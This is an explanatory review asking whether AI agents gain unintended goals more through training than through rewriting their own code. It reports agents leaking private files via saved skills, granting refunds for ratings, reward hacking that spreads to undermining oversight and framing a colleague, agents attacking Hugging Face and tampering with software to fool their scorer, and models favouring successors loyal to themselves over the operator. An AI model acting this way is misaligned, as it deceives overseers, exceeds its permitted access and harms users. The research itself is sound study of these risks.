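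In another experiment, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began giving refunds too freely. Shao and colleagues did not reverse the ratings to see whether the agent would stop, so we can't tell whether it was pursuing refunds or ratings, though ratings are the simpler explanation. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) similarly reports that agents first followed the constraints from their training, then abandoned them as violations repeatedly earned higher rewards.

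The harmful behaviour in the memory experiments depended largely on the stored memories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that harmful responses became much less common when researchers removed the memory. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, just reminding the agent to treat memories as references and not rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. The memories therefore influenced the agent more like bad advice than like a goal built into the model. They could still lead an agent that keeps its memory for years to do a great deal of harm.

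### Does the behaviour carry over to new settings?

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Their agents saved *skills*, written procedures they could look up in later tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts for a new project. The agent looks up the skill and sets up the same leak, though nobody asked for it this time.

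Each test began with nine tasks with harmful aims and nine related harmless tasks. Mao and colleagues then erased everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks involving unfamiliar tools or file types. They had already checked that an agent without the skills did these tasks safely.

Researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All of them saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. On average, the agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the new tasks, compared with 1.5% when all the earlier tasks had been harmless. In a smaller experiment with two of the combinations, the rate was 35.3% after the agents had done three harmful tasks, but it was already 16% before they had done any, so harmful instructions may not be the only source of the problem.

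Unsafe behaviour carried over to new settings, but this does not mean the agents were aiming for it. Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard that removed unsafe steps from skills and made risky skills less likely to come up in later searches. With two of the learning methods, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. An agent whose goal was to leak private files would have looked for another way to leak them, but these agents seem mostly to have followed bad instructions when they found them.

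In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether a change in an agent's behavior would persist after its original instructions were restored. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original but kept the memories. A second model rated how strongly the answers showed the new style. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0 under the edited description and fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so about 68% of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0)).

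This may be a new goal that outlasted the instruction behind it, but the memories came from users who preferred speed and confidence, so the agent may simply have kept giving people what they had asked for. The test also used only five tasks and one family of models. Tallam then ran a larger test with two models from different companies, using memories of general technical questions and answers that had nothing to do with being decisive. Again, the answers did not return to normal. As Tallam acknowledges, almost any extra text might have changed the answers, and there was no comparison that restored the original description and removed the memories.

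An old objective can also persist when nothing in the agent's code has changed. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a simulation spent 15 steps trying to maximise profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions and ran the simulation for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. They may not have detected the change, or may have given more weight to their own earlier messages than to the new prompt.

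If an agent rewrites its code and then keeps pursuing an old objective after the score changes, its history could be the cause, rather than the rewrite. To test whether the rewrite created the goal, researchers would need to compare the agent with one that has the same history but still runs the original code. None of these studies made that comparison.

How long researchers observe an agent also matters. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drew on 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when an agent starts adapting again after a repair. For example, an agent that stops giving unwanted refunds after its owner clears its memory could relearn the habit if another refund earns it a high rating.

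## Are goals more likely to come from training than from code edits?

Agents that rewrite their own code have behaved badly in many ways, but few have shown convincing signs of a new goal. Some much simpler systems have shown stronger signs of one, including a system that learned to play a video game. It couldn't edit code and acquired its goal in training. If unintended goals usually arise this way, forecasters could be right that systems below human level will acquire them, but the usual cause would be training rather than self-rewriting.

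### How training can produce the wrong goal

Many AI systems learn partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things out and receives a reward for doing well, and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward depends only on what the system does, so if two different aims lead to the same behaviour throughout training, they result in the same reward, and the system may end up with either.

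Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a system rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, a system that heads for doors and one that heads for anything red will get the same score. The two behave differently only in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is mainly about cases where training produces a network that itself searches through possible plans and picks the ones that best serve some objective. Researchers choose the objective for training, but the network's own objective is whatever happened to work well during training. Evolution is a loose analogy. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans plan for their own reasons and sometimes decide not to have children.

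This was mostly theory until Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small neural network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

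They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. The agent reached the end of many different levels by different routes, so its behaviour fits the usual test for a goal. It might still have been following a simple rule without planning anything. To separate these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how well two explanations predict the agent's path τ. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward, and in the other it is a "device" with fixed responses. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

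p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

These probabilities are too hard to calculate for a game like CoinRun, so they calculated them only for a much simpler grid world.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Suppose an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin half the time. With a reward of 10 per coin, it averages 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 9.9 points per level, while an agent that goes for the coin averages 10. Without the random levels, both would earn the same reward. Over a long training run, the 1% difference can be enough for an agent to learn to go for the coin.

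In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and collecting them delayed the reward. Collecting keys was an instrumental goal, but the agent pursued it even when it no longer served its original purpose, and the agent hadn't rewritten any code.

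*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition of goal misgeneralisation beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system that can do what its designers intended but consistently does something else.

### Narrow lessons with wide effects

Language models are harder to study than game-playing agents because they learn from so many kinds of text and tasks. Researchers therefore often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code written without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

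This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that it did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character, not just on the code.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. It also notes that earlier researchers had found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in another model, Qwen3-32B. The effect is real but does not occur in every model. It is also only weak evidence of a goal, because a model can give malicious answers to separate questions without steering towards any particular outcome.

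In November 2025, Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to testing for goals with a study of *reward hacking*, the usual name for objective hacking that a model learns in training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or in documents it trained on, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also tried to undermine oversight, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals.

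Training rewarded the cheating, but the wider misalignment is more surprising because it earned no reward. Attempts to reproduce the study with public models have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got models to cheat consistently, but the wider misalignment varied widely. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. One of their most misaligned models framed a colleague in 65% of trials. Across all six tests, however, its average rate of misaligned behaviour was only 12.8%, and this test accounted for about 84% of the total. A comparison model, trained in the same way but without the opportunity to cheat, also became slightly more misaligned.

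Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail, and told it about ways to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

They also repeated the training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. This illustrates the problem in the maze, since the same rewarded behaviour led to different dispositions depending on the context in which the model learned it. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this method in their own models.

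### What were OpenAI's agents after?

Those models were trained specifically to study misalignment. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was using to test hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although this was not part of their task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked into why.

METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system found that 97 showed an interest in the program that would score them, usually in its source code or how it worked. This interest was the main motive for about 60% of the agents. About another 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

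Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks without knowing it, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. When one way of fooling it looked unpromising, they tried others, which is goal-like behaviour. Learning about the scorer was an instrumental goal. The agents seemed to be steering towards a passing score, even when the score no longer had anything to do with the task it was meant to measure.

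Some agents also showed signs of a second aim, which was to help the others. METR's classifier labeled 21 of the 100 agents as partly motivated by this, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. But several of these already thought they had little chance of passing, so they may not have been giving up much.

METR does not report that the agents had rewritten themselves before they developed these aims. Some tampered with the software that ran their commands, but they did so to fool the scorer, so the aim came before the change. Training that rewards high scores is a plausible explanation for the aim, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this is an inference.

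### Comparing the two routes

If a code edit gives an agent a goal, the goal will probably be in text, such as an instruction, a saved note or a scoring rule. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) put a short statement of values in an agent's permanent instructions and kept it fixed while the agent improved itself. Different values led agents to build programs of different size and complexity. Agents told to value openness to change did better on new data, while those told to value tradition and security did worse than agents with no stated values. When the agents could revise their own values, the differences in performance shrank. In this experiment, self-editing seems to have weakened the influence of the original values, but there is no sign that it created a strong new goal.

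A goal that comes from training is stored in the weights, so nobody can simply delete it, and it remains when someone replaces the agent's prompts, memory and tools.

A system also needs much less skill to gain a goal through training. The CoinRun agent couldn't read code, and gradient descent made all the changes to it. To rewrite itself usefully, an agent needs to be a fairly good programmer, and GPT-3.5 mostly failed at this even with a simple scaffold. An accidental edit takes no skill, but it rarely produces a competent agent with a new goal.

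The third difference is that people can read a code edit, but have to use indirect methods to understand a change in weights. They may still miss a code edit's consequences, as could easily happen with the workflow that made an agent refuse fewer harmful requests by combining three answers. *Follow the Gradient* describes work that found "misaligned persona" features inside fine-tuned models. These features are patterns of activity that predict emergent misalignment and can be used to control it. This is progress, but the researchers already knew that these models were misaligned.

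Ordinary tests can miss the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour from models first trained only on insecure code.

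Asking the model may not help either. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then expressed this view consistently, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

Training seems more likely than code edits to give a system below human level an unintended final goal. It can do so in much weaker systems, and every neural network is trained, whereas few rewrite their own code. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers have studied training for much longer and often designed their experiments to produce the wrong goal. Self-modification experiments usually last for tens of rounds and rarely test for goals properly, so they could have missed some.

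### Could an AI pass its goals to a successor?

The two routes could also combine. AI systems now write much of the code that trains new models, so an edit by one system could affect the goals of the next, even unintentionally. If an AI writes a faulty checker for a set of programming tasks, its successor may learn to cheat on them and possibly to misbehave more widely. Jose and Stastny's 103 problems were enough to teach cheating, although every problem was exploitable and the instructions described the cheats.

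Their experiment with documents shows that training data can also have unintended effects. Claude models wrote the documents, which were meant to prevent misalignment. On a combined measure, models trained on them and then rewarded for cheating scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without them. The AI-written data had changed another model's dispositions in a way nobody wanted, but people had chosen what the documents should argue, so Claude was not passing on a goal of its own.

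Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them, which is called *subliminal learning*. In the original demonstration, Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers, then filtered out any reference to owls. A "student" model trained on the numbers still came to prefer owls.

How far this applies to successors depends on how similar the two models are. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted a transfer as successful if the student favoured the animal more than every student in a control group. When teacher and student started as the same small model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When they came from two different model families, 14% of runs succeeded, and the median increase among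 those successful runs was 2.5 points.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns an internal signal that pushes its behaviour towards the teacher's, and that this works mainly when the two share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also found transfer in one small model when they trained all its weights.

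If these results hold for larger models, hidden traits should pass fairly easily from a model to a further-trained version of itself, and much less easily to a new model trained from scratch. But the student models' preference for owls is not a goal, because they did nothing to bring about more owls.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its family of models or its objective. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. They then gave each model a scenario in which it was preparing training data for its successor. The data contained six equal groups of examples, one for each idea of the self, and the model could leave the groups equal or increase one to half of the total.

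The fine-tuned models increased the group that matched their own idea of the self in 67% to 88% of responses, compared with about 17% if they had chosen among the six groups at random. The original models also changed the mixture in 67% of responses, so the tendency to change it existed before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning strongly affected the direction of the change.

In another scenario, the model had to decide whom a more capable successor should follow. The original models chose the human operator 96% of the time. Models that had learned to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose the operator only 41% to 46% of the time, and most of their other responses made the successor a continuation of the model itself.

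These were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. The models had no tools and trained no successors, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the models would act on their answers. The evidence that AI systems pass on goals by shaping training is therefore thin. To test this directly, researchers could take a model with a known unintended goal, let it control the training data for a small successor, and instruct it to make the successor do something else. They could then check whether the successor pursued the first model's unintended goal in new settings, and compare it with a successor whose training data came from a model without that goal.
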